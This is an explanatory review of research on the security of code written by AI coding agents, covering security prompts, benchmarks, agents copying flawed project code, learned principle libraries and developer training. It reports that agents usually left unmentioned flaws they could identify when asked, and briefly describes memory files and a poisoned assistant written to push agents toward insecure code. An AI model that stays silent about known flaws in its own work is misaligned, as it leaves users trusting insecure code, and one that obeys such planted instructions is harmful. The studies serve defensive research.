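The agents' own code had about half as many serious findings, but the agents also installed an average of more than six packages per application instead of three. They often treated the requirements as features to build. Andročec compared 38 pairs of Node.js applications (server programs written in JavaScript) whose specifications mentioned no users or logins. With the paragraph, 36 of the 38 applications included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 without it. OpenSSF had warned about this kind of unnecessary code.

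A warning about a package does not mean that an attacker can exploit the flaw in the application that uses it. The number of serious warnings per installed package did not rise, so the increase came from installing more packages rather than worse ones. All the serious warnings that came only from newly added packages traced back to three of them, including the password-hashing package bcrypt. The known flaws were in the long chain of other software that compiles these packages during installation.

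Some agents happened to choose alternatives that needed no such chain. The 12 applications that used only these alternatives had no serious package warnings, while the other 67 averaged 5.1. The group is small and the agents chose the packages themselves, but the difference suggests that an instruction should name a suitable package as well as the defence it provides. OpenSSF's advice to prefer popular libraries would probably not have helped, because bcrypt is popular. OWASP recommends checking every AI-generated list of packages for known flaws, which would have caught the problem.

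Andročec did not confirm that any of the findings were exploitable. The experiment checked that the applications started, which 386 of the 400 did, but ran no functional tests, so it cannot show whether the security paragraph made features work less well. It also did not compare the paragraph with an equally long one on another subject. The paragraph almost doubled the median time Claude Code took to build an application, from 180 to 350 seconds.

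### A test that found almost no effect

Blain and Noiseux got a much less encouraging result. In one part of *Broken by Default*, they gave five models 50 programming requests, first without security advice and then with a prompt that told them to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. This error occurs when a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. The number of programs with at least one flaw fell from 162 of 250 (64.8%) to 152 (60.8%). Mistral Large and GPT-4o accounted for all of the net improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one fewer flawed program, Llama 3.3 70B wrote one more, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's total did not change.

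Part of the difference between the two experiments comes from how they counted. Andročec counted every finding, while Blain and Noiseux counted programs with at least one. An application that goes from 20 findings to 13 is 35% better by the first measure and no better by the second. All 400 of Andročec's applications had at least three findings, so the paragraph would have made no difference by Blain and Noiseux's measure.

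The experiments also looked for different flaws. Many of Blain and Noiseux's requests were for code in C, where the programmer has to reserve memory explicitly. A typical flawed line was:

```
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

This line reserves space for n whole numbers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, a result above about 4.3 billion starts again from zero. If n is 1,073,741,825, the program therefore reserves only four bytes, then writes more than a billion numbers into the memory that follows. The prompt included a warning about this kind of error, but flaws in memory allocation remained about as common as before, while authentication and cryptography improved slightly.

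Six standard scanners, including CodeQL, missed 88 of the 90 flaws that Blain and Noiseux's mathematical solver proved. However, the proofs depend on the solver's assumptions. Most current computers calculate memory sizes with 64 bits, and on those machines the input in the example would not wrap round. The other 72 programs counted as flawed in the baseline only matched a suspicious pattern, so the 64.8% figure includes unproven vulnerabilities.

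The models probably matter too. Four of the five models in *Broken by Default* answer without reasoning first, and all five are much older than the agents in Andročec's experiment. According to Andročec, BaxBench's researchers found that a general security reminder helped reasoning models but not others. Sun and colleagues gave the same reminder to three agents from 2026, running GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked them to write web back ends from scratch. With it, all three wrote substantially more programs that passed both the functional and the security tests. These researchers tested security by attacking the finished programs, so the benefit of instructions is not just a result of how scanners count flaws.

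### Features that people once built insecurely

Most professional programming adds to existing software. SusVibes, the benchmark from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tests this kind of work with 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each case, human programmers had built a feature with a vulnerability and later fixed the vulnerability. The researchers took the project as it was before the fix, removed the feature, and had an AI agent write a request for it that did not mention security. The coding agent being tested has to rebuild the feature. The researchers then run the project's functional tests and the security tests that came with the original fix.

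The tasks come from projects that average 236,000 lines of code, and the original programmers' secure versions changed an average of 175 lines. One task, from the popular website framework Django, asks for a function that checks a user's password. If the function immediately returns "no" for an account with no usable password, the faster reply lets an attacker work out which usernames exist. The secure version therefore runs a fake check that takes about as long as a real one. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the more obvious solution, which returned "no" immediately and so worked but was insecure.

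The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and agent software. Claude 4 Sonnet with a program called SWE-agent solved the most tasks. It produced working code for 57.0% of tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. No combination exceeded 12.9% on the second measure. The scores for secure code were this low even though the requests included a general reminder about security.

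The researchers then gave Claude 4 Sonnet two stronger kinds of guidance. In one version, the agent first picked likely weaknesses from a list, then wrote the code with them in mind. In the other, the request specified the type of weakness the security tests would check for, which a real user would rarely know.

| Guidance | Working code | Secure working code |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
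| Agent picks likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Request names the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Both kinds of guidance increased the share of working code that was secure but reduced the amount of working code. When the agent picked the weaknesses itself, it solved 13 fewer tasks and produced only five more secure solutions. Some insecure solutions became secure, but some secure ones stopped working. The researchers suggest that an agent thinking about security may neglect some of the feature's requirements. When the guidance named the weakness, the agent solved only three fewer tasks, a difference that could easily be chance.

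The agent was also not very good at predicting weaknesses. It picked an average of 7.2 per task, although most tasks had only one, and it missed about a third of the relevant weaknesses even in solutions that turned out secure. Naming the right weakness was not enough either, because an agent that knows it should avoid leaking information still has to realise that a quick reply leaks information.

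Wang and colleagues saw a similar loss of working code when they used hints to train Qwen, and they interpret it the same way. Their study is not fully independent of SusVibes, since two of its authors worked on both. The prompts that Jahromi and colleagues tested also reduced functionality in three of four languages.

Newer agents do much better on SusVibes, though most of their working code is still insecure. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reports that Claude Code with Fable 5.1 scored 87.2% for working code and 37.4% for code that was both working and secure, after removing solutions that the model had remembered. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reports 82.1% and 34.1% for OpenAI's model. Endor Labs ran both tests and told the agents to follow security best practices, but nothing more specific. It did not test them without that instruction, so the results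 don't show how much the instruction contributed.

An agent given such a general instruction still has to work out how the particular project handles security, as one of Fable 5.1's successes shows. The task was to let users of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, read its error log. The original version served the log as an ordinary file, so anyone on the network could read it without logging in. Fable 5.1 read the code that handled logins and the code that served files, noticed that files bypassed the login check, and built the feature another way. A general list of security rules could not have included that fact, but a team that knew it could have put it in the project's instruction file.

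Guidance in an instruction file is not guaranteed to affect the code. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026), researchers at Ruhr University Bochum wrote files that urged agents to leave out security checks. The changes in the share of secure code ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. This is only indirect evidence about helpful files, because an agent might resist a harmful instruction but still follow a good one.

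### Why scanners and security tests disagree

Andročec's scanners and the SusVibes tests could produce opposite results for the same program because they check different things. A scanner checks a whole application for problems covered by its rules, such as a missing security header. A SusVibes test checks whether one feature withstands one kind of attack. The insecure password function in Django contains no obviously suspicious line, so a scanner would probably miss it. Adding every recommended header would not make that function pass its security test.

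A paragraph of security requirements can influence more choices in a new application, where the agent decides on cookie settings, headers and password storage, than in an established project, where those decisions have usually been made already. Andročec therefore expects such a paragraph to help where it can set defaults, but does not consider it a substitute for review when an agent changes the logic of existing code.

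Both methods also produce errors. Andročec set aside 832 of 7,553 scanner findings as likely false alarms before the analysis. Wang and colleagues found in *AuraForge* that security tests can reject a safe solution because it differs from the original fix. The SusVibes researchers reviewed all their security tests for this problem and revised some of them, and Compagna leaves out tasks whose tests require details that nobody could be expected to guess. The secure rates on such benchmarks may therefore be somewhat too low. But overly strict tests can't explain why naming the weakness helped so little, because the tests were the same with and without the hint.

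### The influence of surrounding code

An agent working in an existing project reads much more code than instructions, and it tends to imitate the code it reads. Sun and colleagues measured this by giving agents the same tasks in two versions of a project, one where similar code elsewhere was secure and one where it was insecure.

In the first experiment, agents wrote 96 web back ends in folders that also held up to five finished, unrelated applications. Compared with having no other applications in the folder, insecure ones lowered the share of new programs that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. The effect was mostly specific to the type of weakness, and applications with flaws that could not occur in the new program made little difference.

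The effect was much larger in the second experiment, where agents filled in missing code in five real C and C++ projects and had to read other parts of each project to do so. The researchers counted a solution as successful if the project compiled and a known attack failed, which is a less thorough test of whether the code works than SusVibes uses. Across 20 pairs of tasks and five models, the success rate averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code in the project was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. In one task, it read a similar function in a neighbouring file. It included a check on the size of the data when that function had one, but not when the researchers had removed the check from that function.

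The general security reminder offset part of this. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 68% of its attempts in the insecure projects and 100% in the secure ones, narrowing the gap from 49 points to 32. The researchers also tried warning agents to be careful with existing code and not to copy bugs from it. The reminder and the warning each narrowed the gap for all five models, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained. In the back-end tasks, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, which suggests that it made agents less inclined to copy any existing code, secure or not.

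Telling agents to follow the project's existing structure and code style made the problem worse, widening the gap in the C and C++ projects to between 39 and 55 points. This is an ordinary request, so a single instruction file could contain a security rule and a style rule that work against each other. Sun and colleagues recommend fixing known flaws in a project before giving an agent new work there, because the agent may copy those flaws into new code.

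The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the flaws they copied. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. This is stronger evidence than Blain and Noiseux's similar test because the agents had to name the flaw, although the researchers did not measure how many false alarms the agents would raise about secure code. The agents rarely mentioned the flaw unless asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of it in 11.8% of its final messages about vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

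These results support OpenSSF's advice to ask for a review after the code is written. So do Kabanov's tests, in which a threat model and a security review helped much more than a reminder to follow best practice. An agent given only a general reminder still has to decide when security matters, whereas a review request makes it reread the code with security in mind. The review takes more computing, and somebody has to request it for every task or build it into the agent's routine.

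## Whether coding agents retain a lesson after fixing a mistake

When a reviewer shows a developer that a query is open to SQL injection, the team expects the developer to fix it and write the next query safely. A coding agent can also fix a flaw that somebody points out, but it won't remember the lesson in later conversations unless the agent or its user writes it down.

In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents avoid a type of weakness after fixing it once. They call its return "vulnerability recurrence". They ran three agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open-weight model from Han and colleagues' web address example. All three used the same model, so any differences between them come from the software around it. But Codex and Claude Code normally run models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which might behave differently.

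### Fourteen sequences of tasks

The tasks came from SeCodePLT, a benchmark of short Python problems with functional and security tests. Guo and colleagues call the variants of each problem a task family. They built 14 sequences covering 12 types of weakness. Each sequence began with a task on which all three agents had written working but insecure code. They showed the agent which security tests had failed, without naming the weakness, and asked it to fix the code. If the fix passed both kinds of test, the agent did zero, three or six unrelated tasks, then two more tasks with the original type of weakness. One was a variant of the task it had fixed, and the other came from a different family.

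In a continued session, the agent received these later tasks in the same conversation, with the failed code and the fix still in its context. In a new session, it had only its instruction files and any notes it had saved. The researchers ran each later task five times under each condition and also gave it to agents that had never seen the earlier flaw.

The agents fixed the first flaw in 36 of 42 cases, or 85.7%. In new sessions, they then wrote working code with the same type of weakness in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had no earlier fix. The difference is the retention gain:

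retention gain = 27.5 − 26.7 = 0.8 percentage points

A gain this small could easily be due to chance. For each of the two kinds of later task, the next table shows how often the weakness appeared in working code, averaged over the three distances from the fix.

| Condition | Variant of the fixed task | Different task, same weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier fix | 36.7% | 18.3% |
| New session after the fix | 34.0% | 19.5% |
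| Continued session | 15.5% | 23.0% |
| New session with the agent's own note | 14.6% | 15.4% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that agents repeat flaws because they don't retain the fixes, not because they can't write secure code. The agents had fixed most of the flaws, and they could apply a fix to a variant of the same task, even after six unrelated tasks, as long as the fix was still in the conversation.

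No agent saved anything about the fix on its own, although the researchers had switched on the agents' memory features. This is more informative than the result for new sessions, which had no way to benefit from the earlier ones without a saved lesson. Anthropic describes a Claude Code feature for this purpose, in which Claude writes notes based on a user's corrections and loads them at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's own models may use it more readily than Qwen did.

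Forgetting also can't explain the results on different tasks with the same weakness, because in a continued session the fix was still in the conversation and it did not help. The agents seem to have learned to repair one program but not to avoid the weakness elsewhere. However, in the team's preliminary study of 135 fixes, continuing the conversation raised the share of secure working code on different tasks from 52.6% to 67.4% for Codex and from 54.3% to 70.9% for Claude Code, but made no difference for Qwen Code.

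### What agents write down

When asked to add what they had learned to their instruction files, the agents wrote a note in 28 of 36 cases. The notes helped with variants of the fixed task about as much as continuing the session did. On different tasks, the weakness appeared slightly less often than without a fix, but the difference could be due to chance.

This may be because nearly half of the notes referred to functions or data fields from the task the agent had just fixed. In the bank example, the agent might write that the balance page needs a parameterised query, but not that every other query does too.

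Developers may write similarly narrow rules. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, cites a survey in which 78% of developers said they had changed their rules to correct an AI error, most often by adding a prohibition. It also cites an experiment in which randomly chosen rules worked about as well as rules people had selected. If that were true of security guidance, the content of an instruction file would hardly matter.

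### Six levels of guidance

Guo and colleagues tested this by giving six kinds of guidance, from a general reminder to a description of the correct solution, to agents that had no earlier fix to draw on. The examples in the table are for a task in which the program stores users' data in a shared cache. If the program sets no limits, an attacker can keep adding data until the server runs out of memory.

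| Guidance | Example for the cache task | Runs with the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5% |
| General reminder | Follow security best practices | 25.3% |
| All 218 OWASP secure coding principles | The full list, including "Validate data length" | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | Check the range and length of data, and shorten long inputs | 23.3% |
| Principle restated for a class of code | When callers can add data to a shared, long-lived store, limit the number and size of entries | 16.7% |
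| Guidance written for the task | Store the data only if the cache and the new entry are both below a fixed maximum size | 6.9% |
| Description of the benchmark's fix | Allow fewer than 10,000 entries, each with fewer than 1,000 items | 8.1% |

Only the last three kinds of guidance had an effect clearly larger than chance. Picking out the relevant principles from the OWASP list improved the result by less than one point, so the list's length was apparently not the main problem. The list also seems to have contained the necessary knowledge for most of the later tasks, since a language model judged that an OWASP principle directly addressed the flaw in 19 of the 27. A second model agreed with its rating on 25 of the 27.

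The principles did not specify where to apply them. "Validate data length" is good advice for the cache, but a programmer still has to realise that the number of entries needs a limit as well as the size of each one. OWASP wrote its principles for developers, who can fill in such details from experience. The restated principle describes the kind of code that needs a check and what to check there. It also requires that data within the limits still go into the cache, so that an agent does not secure the program by rejecting valid input.

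This suggests that teaching materials written for people need rewriting before they are much use to a model. The study did not test people, so it does not show that they learn more from the originals. The lower levels also depended on human help, because the researchers chose the relevant principles by hand, and anyone who writes guidance for a specific task must already know its flaw. The 6.9% figure is therefore a reference point rather than a result users could expect in ordinary work.

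### Hints and feedback from models

A model might be able to write specific guidance for itself. Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) at George Mason University tested this with eight models, of which GPT-4o was the strongest, in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*. Each model first listed five weaknesses that a task might lead to, and the researchers added the list to the request for the program. On the SeCodePLT benchmark, the share of GPT-4o's programs with the targeted weakness fell from 15.0% to 2.6%, but the average reduction across all eight models was only 2.8 percentage points. On another benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 12.4% to 22.3%.

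The hints helped more when they were accurate. When GPT-4o's own list of weaknesses included the right one and described it correctly, its rate on SeCodePLT fell from 13.9% to zero. When the list missed the right one, the rate fell only from 17.6% to 8.2%.

The researchers also gave the models the correct weakness, either by its official name alone or with an explanation of how it could arise in the task. Adding the explanation lowered the average rate by a further 0.7 and 1.8 points on two benchmarks and raised it by 0.4 points on the third. These differences are much smaller than the gap Guo and colleagues found between general and restated principles, possibly because a model can infer what could go wrong from a weakness's name but not from "validate data length". The studies' measures also differ, because Yan and colleagues relied on CodeQL and ran no functional tests.

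A second experiment compared two kinds of feedback on flawed code. Direct feedback was CodeQL's warning, which gives the type of flaw and its location. For explained feedback, GPT-4o rewrote the warning to say why the code was unsafe and how to repair it. In one task, a program unpacked an archive, and an attacker could put "../" steps in a file name to write outside the intended folder. After the direct warning, the model tidied the file names but left the "../" steps in. After the explanation, it checked that every file would end up inside the folder.

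On average, explained feedback lowered the rate of the targeted weakness by about one point more than direct feedback on two benchmarks. It did slightly worse on the third, CyberSecEval. Programs in that benchmark tended to have more flaws each, and the researchers suspect that weaker models could not follow the longer explanations. GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well with its own explanations of the warnings as with GPT-4o's. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with its own explanations than with the direct warnings on all three benchmarks.

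These models are now old, but the source of feedback also mattered in a newer test. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini repair its code over five rounds on CWEval. With feedback from attacks on the running program, its share of secure, working code rose by 25.2 points, to 87%. Feedback from CodeQL added 6.7 points. Feedback from a model that read the source code added nothing, even though the share of programs that model approved rose by 16 points.

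Both studies tested repair within one task, so they show how well feedback corrects a program, not whether the lesson lasts.

### How PRECEPT revises its principles

Guo and colleagues designed PRECEPT to turn such corrections into lasting guidance. It is a library of principles that an agent can consult in every session, with an index in the project's instruction file. PRECEPT starts with principles quoted verbatim from OWASP and other published guides, then revises them repeatedly.

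At each step, the agent attempts a set of training tasks with the current library. Separate copies of the same model examine the failures and look for one of four causes:

- No principle covers the situation.
- The agent did not open the relevant principle.
- The agent read the principle, but its check missed the attack.
- The agent applied the principle so strictly that the program rejected valid input.

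The copies then draft a revision that addresses the cause. For example, the published principle on redirects, which send a visitor to another page, did not stop the agent from redirecting visitors to any address. A later version made the agent check the address but still allowed addresses that began with two slashes, which browsers can treat as links to another site, so PRECEPT revised the check.

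Each draft lesson must describe a class of code and leave out details of the training tasks. An automatic check flagged 147 of 338 drafts for breaking such rules, most often because they reused names from a task. The model evidently tends to write narrow lessons even when the procedure requires general ones.

PRECEPT keeps a revision only if it improves results in fresh test runs, because an agent that fails a task once may pass the next time by luck. In a trial of an earlier version, PRECEPT accepted 68% of revisions that had no real effect when it evaluated them on the same runs that had exposed the failures, compared with 12% when it used fresh runs. PRECEPT also rejects a revision if the agent's score for working code falls clearly more than three points below its score without a library.

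### Results on held-out tasks

The researchers tested the finished libraries on 129 tasks from families that PRECEPT had not used in training. Each cell shows the share of runs that produced working code, followed by the share that produced code that was both working and secure.

| Agent | No guidance | Published principles | PRECEPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 51.3% / 41.7% | 50.7% / 42.5% | 51.4% / 50.6% |
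| Claude Code | 46.3% / 36.9% | 48.9% / 41.5% | 49.8% / 48.5% |
| Qwen Code | 45.0% / 36.9% | 47.6% / 40.7% | 48.9% / 47.8% |

With PRECEPT, 97.1% to 98.5% of the agents' working code was secure, and their code worked no less often than without it. These percentages exclude the roughly half of runs that produced no working code.

PRECEPT also outperformed three other methods that learn from an agent's experience. One of them, from *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), was originally designed to shorten code and reduce costs. Guo and colleagues changed its goal to producing code that works and is secure, and had to write their own version of the software, so the comparison may understate its performance.

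In the 14 sequences, the weakness appeared in 11.5% of runs when the agents received the library for the later tasks and in 15.0% when they had only their own notes. In a separate test, the agents had the library from the start, and in 20 of 42 cases they wrote secure, working code for the first task every time, so there was no flaw to fix.

More than half of Codex's improvement on the held-out tasks came from 10 of the 129 tasks, all involving the missing limits from the cache example. On those 10, Codex wrote secure code in 68% of runs with PRECEPT, but in none without guidance or with the published principles. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a library could become tuned to a benchmark's security tests without making code secure in general.

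One learned principle, to fill in templates with a particular Python function, caused errors outside its intended use. The function misread the double braces in some web page templates, so a page greeted the user as "{Alice}" instead of "Alice". On the command injection tasks, where this happened, Codex's share of working code fell from 69% to 46%.

The libraries also worked well when researchers gave them to a different agent. With a library learned with Qwen, the share of working code that was secure rose from 81.9% to 97.3% for Mistral Medium 3.5, another open-weight model. The libraries transferred less well between programming languages. On CWEval, the library learned from Python tasks improved security in Python, but code in C, C++ and JavaScript worked less often.

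Building each library took at least 35,600 agent runs and required tasks with both functional and security tests. The researchers built only one full library per agent, so they do not know how much the result would vary if they rebuilt it.

### Why the lessons did not help in whole projects

PRECEPT produced no measurable benefit on the real projects in SusVibes. Whether Codex had no guidance, the published principles or a learned library, it wrote working code in about half of the runs, and only 10.5% to 13.5% of that code was secure. The test used 48 tasks and a short training run, so it could have missed a small effect.

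When Codex used the library learned on SusVibes, about half of the tasks it completed insecurely required knowledge of how the particular project handled security. Codex could also apply a relevant principle and still leave the flaw in place. In Jinja, a tool for generating web pages, it followed the principle of neutralising the values of a page element's attributes. But an attacker could use a space in an attribute's name to add another attribute, which could run the attacker's code.

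Lessons from one project were also hard to reuse. During training on SusVibes, 98% of the security problems PRECEPT identified were each specific to one task, compared with 70% on SeCodePLT. Fixing one such problem could barely change the overall score, which made it hard to distinguish useful revisions from random variation.

The agent may also have paid too little attention to the library. A typical SusVibes run involved 108 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command, compared with 9 on SeCodePLT. The library made up 0.11% of the text the model processed. In 10 of the 30 insecure tasks the researchers examined, Codex never opened a principle, and in most of the others it did not return to one after it began editing.

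The project's own code may have had more influence. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to explain their own flawed code from real projects, 76.5% of the explanations cited similar code with a similar flaw elsewhere in the project. These explanations may not reveal the real cause, but they fit the experiments in which changing the surrounding code changed the result. Guo and colleagues plan to test whether showing agents the relevant principles at each edit helps. If it doesn't, they think the agents probably lack knowledge of the project.

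## Trials of training the developers who use AI models

A coding agent that lacks knowledge of a project could get it from the developer, who may know, for example, which bank employees are allowed to see a customer's balance. But the developer has to think to mention this, and recent studies of professional programmers suggest that most don't.

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 developers about security, then watched 14 of them use Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just discussed it. Only two caught flaws that the task description had not pointed out. One noticed that the agent's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained.

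Telling developers that security matters does not solve the problem either. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 freelance developers two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without, and told them that the researchers would evaluate the security of their code. One program had to connect securely to a server, and the other had to get a user's permission to read a Gmail inbox. Copilot raised the share of working solutions to the Gmail task, the harder of the two, from 45% to 91%, but nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot. Only two developers deliberately mentioned security in their prompts, and few realised that their code was insecure.

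Mousavi and colleagues then added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the program could use an outdated encryption protocol, but its responses did not mention three flaws that appeared in every solution to the Gmail task. A developer who had never heard of those flaws would not have known to ask about them.

### Twelve developers before and after training

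Developers might get more secure code from AI models if they were taught what to ask for. *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve developers, half with up to five years of professional experience and half with more. Each developer built part of a Java back end with GPT-5.2, received security training, and then built another part with the same model. The features included logins, password resets, administrator roles and document handling. The requirements described what the system should do but specified no defences.

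The training combined instruction in security, a way of thinking about where in a program each defence belongs, and a structure for prompts. For instance, the developers learned that some flaws come from the settings of a web framework and others from decisions about the application itself, such as who may open a document. Their prompts had to specify four things:

- what the feature should do
- the programming language and framework versions
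- what the program should check, such as a user's identity, permissions and input
- any other security assumptions

A developer who used this structure to request the bank's balance page would have to state who may see a balance.

Two of the researchers reviewed all 24 finished projects by hand and rated each weakness they confirmed as critical, high, medium or low. The main measure was a weighted score for each project:

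score = 4 × critical + 3 × high + 2 × medium + low

Added up over the twelve developers, the results were:

| Measure | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical weaknesses | 24 | 5 | −79% |
| High-severity weaknesses | 80 | 54 | −33% |
| Medium-severity weaknesses | 38 | 33 | −13% |
| Low-severity weaknesses | 20 | 19 | −5% |
| All weaknesses | 162 | 111 | −31% |
| Weighted score | 432 | 267 | −38% |

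After training, scores fell for nine developers, stayed the same for two, and rose for one. If nothing had really changed between the two rounds, a difference this consistent would arise by chance about six times in a thousand. The less experienced developers improved more, but the groups were too small to show whether experience made a difference. Even after training, the average project had more than nine weaknesses.

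The improvement depended heavily on the type of weakness:

| Type of weakness | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Logins, password rules and account recovery | 47 | 26 |
| Permission to use features and data | 30 | 14 |
| Logging, error messages and exposed information | 28 | 20 |
| Sensitive data and cryptography | 16 | 15 |
| Overload and abuse | 13 | 15 |
| Configuration and debugging features | 12 | 8 |
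| Sessions and browser requests | 8 | 8 |
| Other | 8 | 5 |

The number of weaknesses fell by 51, and the first two rows account for 37 of these. The kinds of weakness in these rows also matter, because permissions often depend on an application's own rules, which a developer can state in a sentence. The training did not reduce overload and abuse weaknesses, which include the missing rate limits that Jahromi and colleagues also found hard to remove. Kharma and colleagues suggest that training should cover such weaknesses more directly.

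### Other explanations for the improvement

Every developer worked without training first and with it second, so some of the improvement may come from having already spent a session building similar features with the same model. Kharma and colleagues prepared two sets of tasks and had half of the developers start with each. This guards against one set being easier, but it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of practice. A second group that completed both rounds without training would have shown how much people improve anyway. Kharma and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot prove that the training caused the change.

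The training may also have worked partly by reminding participants that security mattered. This seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because a reminder had little effect in Mousavi and colleagues' study, although that study used different tasks and measures.

It is harder to rule out that the prompt structure produced most of the benefit. The researchers tested all parts of the training together, so they don't know which part helped. If it was mainly the structure, a company might get much of the benefit by putting a template in an instruction file, without teaching anyone. Without any training, fixed security prompts had a clear benefit in Andročec's experiment and very little in Blain and Noiseux's. To find out what the training adds, researchers would have to give the template to untrained developers as well.

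The study's first two authors reviewed the projects, and the paper does not report that they were kept from knowing which projects came before the training and which came after. They each used a written guide, worked independently and then resolved their disagreements, which protects against one person's errors but not against a shared expectation that the training would work. Kharma and colleagues accept that some bias may remain. The drop in critical weaknesses is especially vulnerable to this bias because it depends on how severe the reviewers judged each flaw to be. The total number of weaknesses depends less on such judgments, and it also fell by more than chance would easily explain.

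The study also doesn't show how much of the code was both secure and working. The developers could run acceptance tests to check their progress, but the researchers used the results only to confirm that they could evaluate a project. A back end with fewer finished features has fewer places where a weakness can occur, so a fair comparison would need to show that the developers completed as much after training as before.

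The result is promising but needs repeating, because the trial covered only twelve developers, one model and one web framework. A newer model might also supply, without being asked, some of the defences that these developers learned to request.

### Earlier studies of developers with AI assistants

Before anyone tested this kind of training, researchers asked whether AI assistants made developers' code less secure at all. Their results conflicted.

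In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. The 33 who had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks than the 14 who didn't, and they were more likely to believe that their code was secure. When asked to add a name and age to a database table, 36% of those with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 50% of those without it. The assistant often built the query by joining strings, as in the unsafe version of the bank's query.

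Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Lost at C*. They randomly assigned 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C with or without a Codex assistant. In the functions that compiled, the assisted group had at most 10% more severe flaws per line than the unassisted group. For functions that also passed their tests, the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The assisted students wrote 63% of the flaws in their code themselves, and 36% came from suggestions they accepted. Three of the researchers reviewed the code without knowing which group had written it, a precaution that Kharma and colleagues could have taken too.

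*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) gave 25 participants two C problems, one to solve with Copilot and one without it. Copilot users wrote more secure solutions to the harder problem, but Copilot made no difference on the easier one. Among the 17 people who solved both problems, the average security score was almost the same with Copilot (65.2 out of 100) as without it (66.3).

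The assistants in these three studies were early models that mostly completed code, so the results are poor evidence about current agents. The findings do suggest that an assistant's effect depends on the task and on who is using it.

### Whether security knowledge helps people who use AI

In Perry and colleagues' study, participants who had taken a security class tended to write more secure code across the five tasks. This association was about as strong as the one between using the assistant and writing less secure code, although both were only borderline statistically significant. Those who had taken a class may have done better possibly because people with security experience were choosier about the assistant's suggestions. On the database task, they copied about 7% of its outputs into their code, compared with 25% for the others. But students who choose a security class may already be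 more careful, so the association doesn't prove that the class helped.

A larger and newer study found no such benefit. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers, most of them freelancers, build a small Python web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version, or no AI. The researchers gave each working application one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided. The average scores were 2.07 with the free version, 2.26 with the paid version and 1.81 without AI, but the differences were not statistically significant.

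Developers with more years of programming experience wrote more secure code. The paper gives two figures for the size of this effect, both positive. Developers with security experience averaged 1.95, compared with 2.20 for those without any, which is no clear difference. The researchers relied on developers' own reports of their security experience and counted a course, a degree, a job in the field or a hobby, so this result does not show that security training is useless.

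Two other studies had similar results. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) found that developers were more likely to write vulnerable code when using a tool manipulated to suggest it, whether or not they had security expertise. *Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (Ferrari, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 cybersecurity master's students who used ChatGPT to fix flaws in a web application. Those who used it in more ways, such as refining its code or exploring alternatives, got better grades, while prior expertise made no clear difference. With so few students, though, the study could have missed a substantial benefit of expertise.

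Knowing about security and applying it while working with an AI seem to be partly separate skills. The developers Bappy and colleagues observed could discuss vulnerabilities in an interview and still leave security out of their prompts a few minutes later. Kharma and colleagues' training made security part of every prompt, which may be why it appeared to work where general experience did not.

### Secure-coding courses before AI

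Software is still full of flaws after decades of advice to train programmers, and this gives Grimes's argument that the time for such training has passed much of its force. These flaws would show that training fails only if most developers had received it. Of the 159 developers in Jost and colleagues' study, only 45 reported a security course or other training, and 63 reported no security experience.

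There is little controlled evidence on whether conventional courses work. *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?* (Espinha Gasiba and Lechner, 2021) surveyed more than 190 industrial developers about secure coding guidelines and concluded that they needed more education. The survey measured awareness and compliance, so it supports the need for training but does not test whether training works. *Awareness of Secure Coding Guidelines in the Industry* (2021) notes that very few empirical results existed on how far developers follow such guidelines. Some companies have tried more engaging formats, such as the security games in *CyberSecurity Challenges for Software Developer Awareness Training in Industrial Environments* (2021), but raising awareness does not necessarily change the code people write.

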